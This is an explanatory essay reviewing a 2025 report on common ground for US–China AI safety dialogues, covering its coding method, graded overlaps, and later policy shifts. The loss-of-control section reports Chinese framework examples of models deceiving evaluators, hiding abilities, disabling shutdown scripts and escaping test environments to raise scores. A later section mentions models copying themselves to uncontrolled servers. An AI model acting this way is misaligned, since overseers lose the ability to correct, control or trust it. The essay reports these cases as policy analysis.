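# Common ground for US–China dialogue on AI risk: the report by Siddiqui and co-authors

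## The report and how it measures agreement

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and since 2023 their governments, scientists and companies have held occasional talks about the risks. In January 2025, Siddiqui, Loke and six colleagues published *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, a report on what such talks should cover. They compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries to find risks that worry both sides and governance methods that both already favour. They expected future talks to be more likely to make progress on topics where the two countries' positions are already close.

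Diplomats sort talks like these into tracks. Track I means official talks between governments, and Track II means unofficial talks between scientists, scholars, former officials or company staff of different countries. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published separate reports on these talks, including Guest, Aird and Heide's *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) and Guest and Williams's *Topics for Track IIs* (2024). Track 1.5 meetings mix officials with outsiders. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that one in Beijing in August 2026 brought Chinese government agencies and think tanks together with American participants such as the Asia Society. The tracks matter for both the report's method and its advice, because the best evidence of agreement depends on who will take part. Two governments preparing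 for Track I need to know each other's official positions, while scientists preparing for Track II can work with much less information.

### Authors and versions

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published the first version of the report on 20 January 2025. The lead author, Saad Siddiqui, is an affiliate of the group and works at the Safe AI Forum. According to the group's profile of him, his work there supports the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track II series for senior scientists from China and the West. He therefore has first-hand knowledge of such meetings and a stake in their success. His co-authors work at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard, George Washington University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, except for one, who is independent. None of them lists a Chinese institution, though Siddiqui studied at Tsinghua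 University in Beijing and completed an intensive Mandarin programme.

A revised version, *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. "AI Risks" replaced "AI Safety" in the title, and Lujain Ibrahim moved from sixth to second in the list of authors. The January summary opens with the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the potential for serious harm from advanced AI systems, while the conference abstract opens with "responsible AI development" and gives the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems as examples of shared concern. The new framing suits the audience, since many FAccT researchers work on bias and accountability and associate "AI safety" with a narrower worry about catastrophe.

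The question and basic design stayed the same. Readers will see both titles, since the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the January one in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

### From documents to grades

The authors collected their documents in April 2024. The final set of 44, 30 Chinese and 14 American, includes government policy and companies' own governance documents. The authors read them in the original languages, which matters because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". A translator has to choose between the two, and a researcher comparing the countries would want to make that choice herself.

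They left out international declarations, think-tank reports and most policy made below the national level. There is a good case for each of these exclusions:

- Negotiators write a declaration so that everyone can sign it. Counting one as evidence would mean counting agreement that diplomacy had already produced, often by keeping the wording vague.
- A think-tank report gives the views of its authors, who may have no influence on policy at all.
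- A rule from one city or one state need not match the national position, and the national position is what an official brings to a bilateral meeting.

The third exclusion does have a drawback on the American side, where state legislatures write their own AI laws and American developers have to obey them.

Siddiqui and colleagues then coded the documents, labelling each relevant passage so that passages on the same subject could be grouped together. They adapted their labels from the categories of AGORA, Georgetown University's archive of AI governance documents. AGORA's editors tag every document by the risks, applications and governance strategies it addresses. The categories are detailed enough that the archive's entry for a single American document, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), lists fourteen governance strategies. Researchers who invent categories while reading can unintentionally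 shape them around the agreement they hope to find. This is harder to do with a list that someone else made for another purpose, though the protection is only partial because Siddiqui and colleagues adapted the list.

The coding produced 430 quotations, spread unevenly over the documents.

| | Documents | Quotations | Quotations per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 189 | 13.5 |
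| China | 30 | 241 | 8.0 |
| Both | 44 | 430 | 9.8 |

The last column shows the number of quotations per document. An average American document supplies two thirds more quotations than an average Chinese one, so if one of the fourteen American documents goes out of date, more of the evidence is affected.

After sorting the quotations, the authors compared the American and Chinese passages on each risk and each governance method, and graded the overlap as strong, moderate or weak. Two authors graded each case independently, then compared their grades and settled any disagreements by discussion.

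This is a common procedure in qualitative research, and two independent readers are a good deal better than one. What Siddiqui and colleagues do not supply is a formal statistic of reliability. The usual choice would be Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement between two graders for the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the graders agreed, and p_e is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that two graders agreed on 70% of cases and each used the three grades equally often. They would have agreed on 33% of cases by chance, so kappa would be 0.37 divided by 0.67, or about 0.55. By the usual rule of thumb, that is moderate reliability.

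Without such a number, a reader cannot tell whether the two graders nearly always agreed or disagreed on a third of the cases, because discussion produces a single grade either way. The difference between strong and weak overlap is probably still reliable, but a one-step difference, such as that between moderate and weak, is less so.

The scale also grades only how much the two countries' documents agree, with no grade for active opposition. Two governments can both praise transparent algorithms in general and still object to almost everything the other does in the name of transparency. Similar documents also contain plenty of conflict. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), published three months after the January version, focuses largely on disagreements in the two countries' policy statements,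 and names the United Kingdom and Japan as partners for Washington in case growing competition rules out work with China. Neither reading refutes the other. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged taking "one specific angle", and they used their judgement to set aside topics that either side would find too sensitive. But they did this after the grading, so a strong grade doesn't by itself show how sensitive a topic is.

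### Governments on one side, companies on the other

The report quotes a different mix of sources for each country, which weakens its comparison. Documents from the executive branch supply 161 of the 189 American quotations (85%), while companies supply 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations (48%). In many cases, then, the report compares the words of the US government with those of a Chinese company.

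A company's statement of principles commits at most the company, which may have written it with customers or foreign regulators in mind. A Chinese developer's promise to test its models against attack is useful to know about, but a Chinese diplomat does not have to defend that promise in a meeting with Americans. Where a grade of strong overlap depends on such statements, it is evidence about Chinese industry and only indirectly about the Chinese government.

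The quotations from Chinese AI companies do provide some evidence of the government's position, though it is weak and counts for less than a regulation. These companies work under close supervision, so their public documents are unlikely to stray far from what regulators want. A theme that recurs in them probably has official approval, or at least faces no official objection.

The imbalance in sources weakens the evidence for Track I because the report quotes little from the Chinese government itself. The report also recommends talks between companies, but 161 of its American quotations come from the executive branch and only 28 from all other American sources. That leaves very little from American AI companies, some of the best known in the world, to compare with the statements of their Chinese rivals. A better design would have graded governments against governments and companies against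 companies, then shown where the two sets of grades differ. The published totals reveal the imbalance, but a reader who wants to know whether a particular grade depends on it has to check the individual quotations.

### The Biden order and the argument from continuity

Much of the American side comes from a single broad text, the Biden AI order of October 2023. The order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), opens by warning that irresponsible use of AI could worsen "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", displace workers, stifle competition and endanger national security. It also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government.

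President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) records. The Oxford group published the report the same day, so a large part of its American evidence was no longer US policy by the time most readers could have read it.

In the conference version, Siddiqui and colleagues reply that American AI policy has continuities from one administration to the next. If so, the order is still a fair guide to what American officials care about, even though it no longer has legal force. Later policy supports this much more on some subjects than on others.

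The reply is weak on social harms. The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, praises the revocation, saying the Biden order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. CSET, a Georgetown research centre, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, but the instruction still shows the administration's position. The framework is also one of the report's main American sources. Any grade of overlap that relies on American concern about bias or disinformation describes the government of early 2024.

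The reply is much stronger on national security. The same plan calls for federal testing of the most advanced models, and Bullock (2025) listed its section on national security risks, including cyberattacks, first in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. According to AGORA's copy, the plan also includes a research programme on interpretability (understanding why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack, as well as regular meetings of agencies and researchers on how to test AI systems. If these passages were undated, a reader could easily attribute them to the Biden administration.

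The testing itself continued through the change of government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models before release for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, traces this process to the Biden administration. In June 2026 Trump signed his own order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which requires agencies to build a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models. Agencies must also design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.

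Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, called the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. Their reading and the continuity argument can both be right, because the testing of models for dangerous capabilities continued while presidential statements moved away from oversight and then part of the way back. This is a problem for the report, whose American evidence consists mostly of presidential statements, the part of policy that changes fastest.

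The report grades both concerns and governance methods, and a country can remain concerned about a risk while changing how it governs it. The Biden order made some reporting compulsory. The 2026 order is voluntary, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. American officials in 2024 and 2026 might agree on why an AI-assisted cyberattack is dangerous but differ widely on what a government may require of a developer. The grades for governance methods are therefore more out of date than those for risks, even within national security.

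A tool can also stay in use while its purpose changes. The Action Plan has CAISI evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Both countries endorse evaluation, but this use of it is unlikely to improve talks with Beijing. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that at the policy level the two countries are further apart on AI than at any time in the past decade. As evidence, it cites the American habit of renaming "safety" bodies. It says "safety" suggests a danger that both countries face, while "security" suggests an advantage over a rival. This argument seems too strong for model testing, where the work looks much the same under the new name, but it is a fair warning about tone. Official contact was slower to resume than the testing record might suggest, and Asia Times (2026)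 described the talks planned in July 2026 as the first official US–China AI dialogue under Trump.

The comparison would be harder to repeat with current documents. In 2024 a researcher could read the American position on testing frontier models in a long public order, but by late 2026 much of the detail was in documents that nobody outside the government and its partners could quote. The benchmark in the 2026 order is classified. The administration finished the voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not made it public by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that several agencies are competing to lead the process, which it calls voluntary, contested and incomplete.

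## Where the two countries' documents agree and differ

American and Chinese documents agree more about the risks of AI than about how to govern it. Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap on seven of eight risks, but on only eight of thirteen governance methods. They graded overlap as strong when most of the passages they compared showed the same understanding, moderate when the passages partly agreed but differed in some important way, and weak when most of them pointed to different understandings or emphases.

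| Risk | Meaning | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Limited user transparency | People cannot find out key facts about a system or about the basis of its decisions | Strong |
| Poor reliability | A system fails in normal use | Strong |
| Lack of robustness | A system fails in unusual conditions or under attack | Moderate |
| Bias and discrimination | Outputs are unfair to some groups, for example by race or gender | Moderate |
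| Lack of interpretability and explainability | Nobody can tell how a system reached an output, or what the output means | Moderate |
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, persuasion and self-replication | Moderate |
| Weak cybersecurity | Attackers can break into the systems that developers use to build, store or run AI | Moderate |
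| Lack of privacy | A system uses or reveals personal information without permission | Weak |

| Governance method | Meaning | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for safety | Applying AI to make AI systems or society safer | Strong |
| Convening stakeholders | Bringing together companies, officials, experts and the public | Strong |
| Governance development | Creating new rules or institutions for AI | Moderate |
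| Technical solutions | Engineering measures against risks, such as watermarks | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Systematic tests of AI systems | Moderate |
| Adversarial testing | Tests in which the tester tries to make a system misbehave | Moderate |
| External auditing | Checks by an independent outsider | Moderate |
| Licensing or registration | Developers or users get a regulator's permission, or formally notify it | Moderate |
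| Risk assessments | Identifying, and sometimes measuring, the ways a system could cause harm | Weak |
| Disclosure | Giving outsiders information about AI systems | Weak |
| Input controls | Limits on the sale or use of data and computing power | Weak |
| Liability | Civil or criminal penalties for unlawful actions | Weak |
| Pilots and testbeds | Trials that a government runs or supports | Weak |

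The summary table in the conference version differs from this in two places. It omits governance development, which is graded as moderate in the text, and it lists "watermarking" instead of technical solutions, although the text also covers privacy-enhancing technologies (tools for using data without exposing personal details). The two countries agree on labelling AI-generated content, but American documents put much more emphasis on privacy tools, so listing only "watermarking" overstates the agreement on technical solutions.

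### What the grades rest on

The two risks on which the documents overlap strongly, reliability and transparency, are also the least contentious. NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure. China's industry ministry and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked institute that tests AI models, use the word in much the same way. Few governments would argue for unreliable products, so this agreement leaves little to negotiate. On transparency, a standard from TC260, the Chinese committee for cybersecurity and AI safety standards, requires companies to disclose specific facts about their models. Chinese rules from 2021 already required services to tell users how they choose the content they recommend.

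The evidence for the two strong governance grades is more mixed. On using AI for safety, the Biden AI order closely matches a report by the Chinese company Tencent. The order told federal departments to try out AI for finding and fixing software flaws, and the report describes AI that spots cyber threats in web traffic. But Siddiqui and co-authors also count a paper by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, which favours wide access to language models as a defence against harm. An American official could reject that argument about who should have AI and still want AI to fix software. On convening, the Chinese evidence includes scholars' draft laws and the lists of authors on technical standards. These lists show that companies, academics and officials worked on the same text, but not how much influence each had.

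On topics with moderate grades, the documents often differ on who must act and for whom. American demands for adversarial testing focus on the most powerful general-purpose models, while the Chinese requirements apply to AI systems of all kinds. American companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders test their models, whereas the Chinese company Alibaba, in a white paper, presents testing by a neutral third party as an option for firms that cannot do it themselves. Developers in both countries test for bias, but the Chinese company Baichuan acknowledges that its models may not account for biases that matter outside China.

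Siddiqui and colleagues do not discuss the weak items in detail because they limited their analysis to areas of strong and moderate overlap. The weak grade for privacy may partly reflect their choice of documents. They collected texts specifically about AI, which left out China's Personal Information Protection Law, as they acknowledge. The weak grade for risk assessments may also be out of date for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, released in September 2025, introduced a scheme for categorising and grading AI risks. A more specific draft standard followed in July 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026).

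### Chemical and biological weapons

Documents that use the same terms can reflect different worries, as with chemical weapons. When CAICT published the first results of its AI safety benchmark (a standard set of tests) in April 2024, hazardous chemicals were one of more than twenty items. CAICT filed them under "content security", in a subcategory for violations of law that also included gambling and pornography. The Biden order focused on what people could do with a model's help. It framed the risk as how much AI adds to what a weapon maker could already find on the internet, weighed against how much it helps defenders.

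Researchers call this added risk "uplift". In its simplest form it is a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model and the internet) − P(success with the internet alone)

A content test and an uplift test can give opposite results for the same model. A chatbot that repeats a school textbook's paragraph about a toxic chemical may fail a content test, but its uplift is close to zero because anyone can find the textbook. A chatbot that refuses every question mentioning a weapon would pass the content test, but its uplift could be large if it still solves the laboratory problems on which a would-be attacker is stuck. CAICT later renamed its category "bottom lines/red lines", which sounds closer to the American view, but the test itself may not have changed.

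TC260 also mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons in a 2024 standard, but removed the mention from a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues nonetheless describe the overlap on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as "quite strong". This seems generous, since the main Chinese evidence was one item in a benchmark and the passage TC260 removed.

Later Chinese texts support the claim much better. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Framework 2.0 includes the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons among its risks, although the Communist Party's focus on content remains. Two months before Framework 2.0 was released, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed models for risks from biological and chemical misuse, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomous AI research. Concordia AI, a Chinese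 AI safety organisation, has since started a public platform that tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In September 2026 Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that China's AI regulator had also flagged biological and loss-of-control risks.

American presidential policy has moved the other way. The White House order of June 2026 on advanced AI does not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. CAISI's tests of new models still cover biosecurity and chemical weapons, but a researcher who repeated the comparison using presidential orders would find less American material on these weapons than in 2024.

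### Cyberattack and loss of control

Siddiqui and colleagues gave the two countries' common ground on dangerous capabilities a single grade of moderate, though the category covers several different abilities. In 2024 they found some common ground on cyberattack, because the Biden order mentioned autonomous cyber capabilities and a TC260 document mentioned AI-written malware. They found limited Chinese recognition of persuasion as a danger, though Chinese regulators had long worried about algorithms that sway public opinion. American documents discussed self-replication and escape from human control far more than Chinese ones did.

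Cyberattacks are now the clearest area of agreement. The June 2026 order is mostly about them. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, has a subsection on AI's effects on cybersecurity. It describes attackers who need only give instructions in ordinary language, and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that launch attacks nobody ordered. In October the Chinese government proposed banning the export of AI technology for generating malicious code, as Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* in the Chinese magazine South Reviews.

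The balance between the two governments' texts on loss of control has partly reversed. China's Framework 3.0 lists models that deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It includes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, or escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems to improve their scores. The American order of June contains nothing comparable, although the 2025 US AI Action Plan includes research on controlling AI systems.

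The grade for dangerous capabilities would therefore rise. Cyberattack would probably deserve a strong grade on its own, but the whole category would stay between moderate and strong because the American order is narrow. The Chinese evidence also has limited legal force. In an interview with CCTV News (央视新闻), *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng described Framework 3.0 as non-compulsory guidance, but added that regulators could still measure companies against it.

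### Evaluations

In 2024 both governments wanted standard tests of AI models before and after release. The Biden order called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", and China's standards agency wanted common evaluation methods. But the order made clear that the government needed to know about cyber and CBRN capabilities, while Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content. Baichuan, for instance, published tests of its models' general abilities and alignment (how well they follow human values and intentions) but none of dangerous capabilities.

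Chinese testing has since broadened, although much of the work on extreme risks comes from outside government. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, a July 2026 commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia require tests of extreme-risk capabilities before release, and that TC260's standards reflect a similar approach. This describes the trend fairly, but a laboratory's framework does not bind the rest of the Chinese industry. The state's priorities still seem different. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, describes a new state-led benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

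Framework 3.0 also changes who does the testing. An expert CCTV News interviewed for *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) said that it combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This is closer to the American preference for outside testing than Alibaba's white paper was. An official from a centre under China's internet regulator said in the same report that the country still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails.

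In the United States, cyber testing has become more specialised and more secret. Alongside the classified benchmark, the June order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, deBlanc-Knowles notes that cyber evaluation was originally part of CAISI's job and warns that companies may not know which agency to work with.

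Secrecy makes it hard to build on whatever agreement exists. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory, also chairs a Chinese working group on AI safety standards, and one of its vice-chairs represents CAICT. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, Zhou suggested exploring ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. To do this, each country normally needs to know what the other tested and how. With a classified American benchmark, mutual recognition could cover at most parts of CAISI's work.

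The grade for evaluations would rise, but it would still not be strong. Chinese testers now share American testers' interest in cyber, biological and chemical risks, an interest that was hard to find in Chinese documents in 2024. However, the two countries' official benchmarks still measure different things.

### Registration

The moderate grade for licensing and registration covers two systems with different purposes. Under the Biden order, developers had to notify the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), or more than 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. Training computation is a rough stand-in for ability, useful because developers know roughly how much a model will need before they train it, when nobody can be sure what it will be able to do.

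In China, companies must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration of China if their services can sway public opinion or mobilise people. A small model in a popular news app could therefore need filing in China but no report in the United States, and the reverse could be true of a huge model that a company used only for its own research. Siddiqui and colleagues saw both countries moving towards stricter oversight of more capable models. However, the filing system in force in China did not depend on capability, and their Chinese evidence came from draft laws by scholars and industry experts.

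Most of the American half of the comparison has since ceased to apply. The reporting duty ended with the Biden order, and the June 2026 order offers only a voluntary scheme, in which developers can ask the government whether a model is a covered frontier model and give the government early access to it. This might still count as registration, because the report's definition includes merely encouraging developers to notify a regulator. But whether the American scheme covers a model now depends on the model's cyberattack capabilities.

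China has kept its filing system. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* names model filing, along with content moderation and data compliance, as a main focus of Chinese AI regulation in recent years. Then, in October 2026, the number 10^26 appeared in a Chinese proposal. The Ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology (商务部、科技部), in *公告2026年第48号* (2026), proposed export limits on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until 15 November. According to Rong, the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

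- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model;
- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

Because a model only has to meet one condition, the draft could cover models that would have fallen below the American threshold. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, so they can have more than 2 trillion parameters with relatively little training computation.

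Companies already have to register before they export any of the listed technologies, for example by selling the intellectual property, licensing it for use abroad or coming under foreign control. This requirement doesn't affect ordinary use of Chinese apps and online models by people abroad. Technology that is already open-source is exempt, and Caixin (财新网), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), reports that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences.

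The Biden order and China's draft use the same threshold, 10^26, for different purposes. The order used it to identify models whose safety the government should know about, while the draft uses it to identify technology that should not be transferred to foreigners without permission. Rong links the Chinese proposal to the American company Meta's failed attempt to buy Manus, an AI agent company that began in China. Both measures require a developer to tell its government about a powerful model, but a Chinese export register would give American officials little to discuss except the restrictions themselves, so the grade for registration would fall, probably to weak.

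### Theft of model weights

The two countries' documents are most alike in their concern about the theft of model weights. Anyone who copies these learned numbers can run the model without training it. The Biden order and the companies' voluntary commitments to the White House together covered disclosure of who held the weights of powerful models and how they protected them. In China, an industry report noted the possibility of model theft as early as 2021. Tencent later described measures against leaks from inside a company, and a Chinese standards body told providers to separate the computers that train models from those that run them.

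These measures address the same problem, and an engineer from either country would recognise most of the other's list. The published grades do not show this overlap because the authors combined weight theft with general software security under "weak cybersecurity". They found only two relevant American documents on software security but much wider attention to it in China, so the combined grade was moderate. Weight theft could reasonably have received a strong grade if it had been graded separately.

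The texts of 2026 suggest that both governments still worry about theft. China's Framework 3.0 lists stolen model weights among the possible results of flaws in chips and computing networks. The US order of June aims to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". In Washington, "adversaries" usually includes China, so the two governments may share a fear of theft while suspecting each other. Framework 3.0 also lists among its supply chain risks countries that use export controls to cut others off from chips and software, evidently referring to the United States.

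Theft also matters less to developers who publish their models' weights, because anyone can already download them. Rong notes that DeepSeek has published the full weights of its V4-Pro model, and that Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, two of the largest Chinese models, also have open-source versions. Framework 3.0 does warn that users can remove the safety mechanisms from open models, and that developers cannot then repair every copy. Protection against theft remains important for Chinese models before release and for closed ones such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

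## From shared concerns to topics for talks

Siddiqui and colleagues started with the areas of agreement and removed topics that were too sensitive or linked to existing tensions between the two countries. They then suggested who should discuss each remaining topic, which resulted in four recommendations.

| Topic | Who should discuss it | Evidence of common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities, and keeping those capabilities from non-state actors | The two governments, in Track I talks | Moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities and evaluations, with similar worries about weapons and stolen model weights |
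| Technical standards for reliability, robustness and adversarial testing | Governments and companies, in standards bodies | Strong overlap on reliability, moderate on the other two |
| Content provenance | Companies, in industry groups | Support in both countries for labelling AI-generated content |
| Compute thresholds, model registration and using AI for safety | Scholars and other experts, in Track II talks | Strong overlap on using AI for safety, moderate on registration |

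Governments are the natural participants in talks on dangerous capabilities because they hold much of the secret knowledge about weapons that thorough testing requires. Non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, are also a convenient topic for diplomats because neither government has to accuse the other.

The authors suggest discussing technical standards in existing bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, or in new ones. They would limit these talks to the safety of commercial products. The limit matters because a method that keeps a delivery robot working in bad conditions could do the same for a military one.

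Content provenance means marks or records that show where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for attaching such a record to a file with a cryptographic signature, so that software can detect later tampering. These marks and records are more useful if software in both countries can read them, so the authors want industry groups to admit Chinese companies to their discussions or hold a separate series of talks with them.

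The Track II topics are newer ideas, which scholars can explore without committing their governments to anything. One example is where to set a compute threshold like the one in the Biden order.

### The argument from overlap to topic

The reasoning behind these choices has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Rivals can cooperate where they share an interest.
2. The policy documents that a country writes for use at home reveal its interests.
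3. Talks go best where the two countries' interests overlap and the subject is not too sensitive.
4. The two countries should therefore talk about the less sensitive topics on which their domestic documents agree.

Siddiqui and co-authors use nuclear safety during the Cold War to support the claim that rivals can cooperate. One of the co-authors, Jeffrey Ding, has published a study of how countries share nuclear safety technology with their enemies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites his study for a case from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries clearly gained from preventing an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving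 away weapon secrets.

AI safety techniques often fail that last condition. Training a model on human feedback, where people rate its answers and developers adjust it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer, makes it both safer and more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. An American official could therefore agree with China that models should be safe and still refuse to share the technique.

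McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, questions whether the Cold War is a good guide to dealing with China. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and earlier worked on arms control with Russia. He argues that nuclear negotiations with Moscow achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 frightened both sides, and that Chinese leaders have had no such experience. This objection is stronger against treaties than against sharing safety devices, which one country can simply give away. Biden and Xi Jinping also agreed in November 2024, without a comparable crisis, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls that agreement sensible but thinks it is probably the only one of its kind.

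The premise about documents is weaker. A domestic policy text is good evidence that officials have noticed a risk, but it rarely shows how they rank that risk against their other aims. McGuire believes Beijing worries more about falling further behind in AI than about terrorists using it. If he is right, Chinese negotiators would spend their time on access to chips even if Chinese documents closely matched American ones on biological weapons.

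Something like this seems to have happened in May 2024, when the two governments held official AI talks in Geneva. Siddiqui and co-authors had collected their documents a month earlier, so much of the common ground already existed on paper. According to McGuire, the American experts described the greatest shared risks while the Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in their Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also report that the discussion moved to politics and trade. They blame the choice of delegates, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Both accounts are American and describe only one meeting, but they suggest that overlap between documents is not enough to keep a conversation on topic.

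The recommendations also depart from the premise that talks go best where interests overlap. The recommendation with the highest stakes, on dangerous capabilities, addresses a subject with moderate overlap. Two subjects with strong overlap, transparency to users and convening stakeholders, have no recommendation of their own.

Siddiqui and colleagues seem, sensibly, to have weighed how much each country needs the other's help, which their grades do not measure. A Chinese rule that requires apps to tell users how they work is equally effective whatever American apps do, so the two governments can agree on it without needing to meet. But a pathogen that a terrorist designed with the help of either country's models could kill people in both. In the conference version, Siddiqui and colleagues concede that the topics with common ground are not necessarily those on which dialogue would be most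 valuable. If they had graded the need for cooperation separately, readers could have seen where they put importance ahead of agreement.

### Choosing topics by what they might leak

Guest and Williams started from a different question in their May 2024 brief for IAPS. They asked which topics experts could usefully discuss at Track II meetings without giving away sensitive information, and they looked for two kinds of leak:

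- **Proliferation** is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities (those with both civilian and military uses).
- **Unintended capabilities disclosure** is the spread, against a government's wishes, of information about how advanced its country's systems already are.

The second kind of leak can happen without anyone revealing a technical detail. If one country's participants talk mostly about AI-assisted cyberattacks, their counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that that country's newest models have become good at them. News that a developer has started testing for a particular danger can have the same effect.

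Guest and Williams found lower-risk topics under seven themes, from lessons about regulation to technical work such as detecting when a model behaves abnormally. Many of these topics, including outside audits, adversarial testing and measures against proliferation to third countries, fit well with the choices of Siddiqui and his co-authors. The clearest difference is over tests of dangerous capabilities. Guest and Williams divide these capabilities into offensive ones, such as knowledge of how to build biological weapons, and evasive ones, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server that its developer doesn't control. They would share technical details only about tests for evasive capabilities.

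Their reason is that testers deliberately bring out the ability in question, through careful prompts or extra training, to find out the most a model can do. A rival who learns how to run a good test for cyberattack skills therefore also learns something about how to produce them. It is much harder to see how a rival could benefit from a model that escapes everyone's control.

The two sets of advice conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different meetings. A government in official talks can decide what to disclose, while a scientist at a Track II meeting may reveal something by accident. But official talks still carry a risk of proliferation, since a testing method is just as useful to a rival when an official explains it as when a scientist does. The recommendation for governments would be safer if it distinguished sharing the methods of weapons-related tests from sharing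 the results or the general rules for running them.

Siddiqui made a similar point in the April 2025 paper, which he led jointly with Bucknall. It examined four areas of technical cooperation: verification (ways to check claims about AI systems), shared protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Bucknall and colleagues asked whether work in each area might advance AI capabilities generally, help a rival, expose sensitive information or give someone an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They judged verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations. They suggest that rivals can still cooperate on evaluations without revealing secrets by concentrating on subjects such as false or biased content.

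These findings support the recommendations on standards and provenance. Standards mostly record what both sides already know, and Bucknall and colleagues count methods for identifying AI-generated content as a form of verification. They warn that governments and companies use standards bodies to advance their own interests, though they consider Chinese misuse of the process the exception. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) likewise rates non-technical topics as lower risk, including risk management frameworks, red lines and lessons from running a safety institute.

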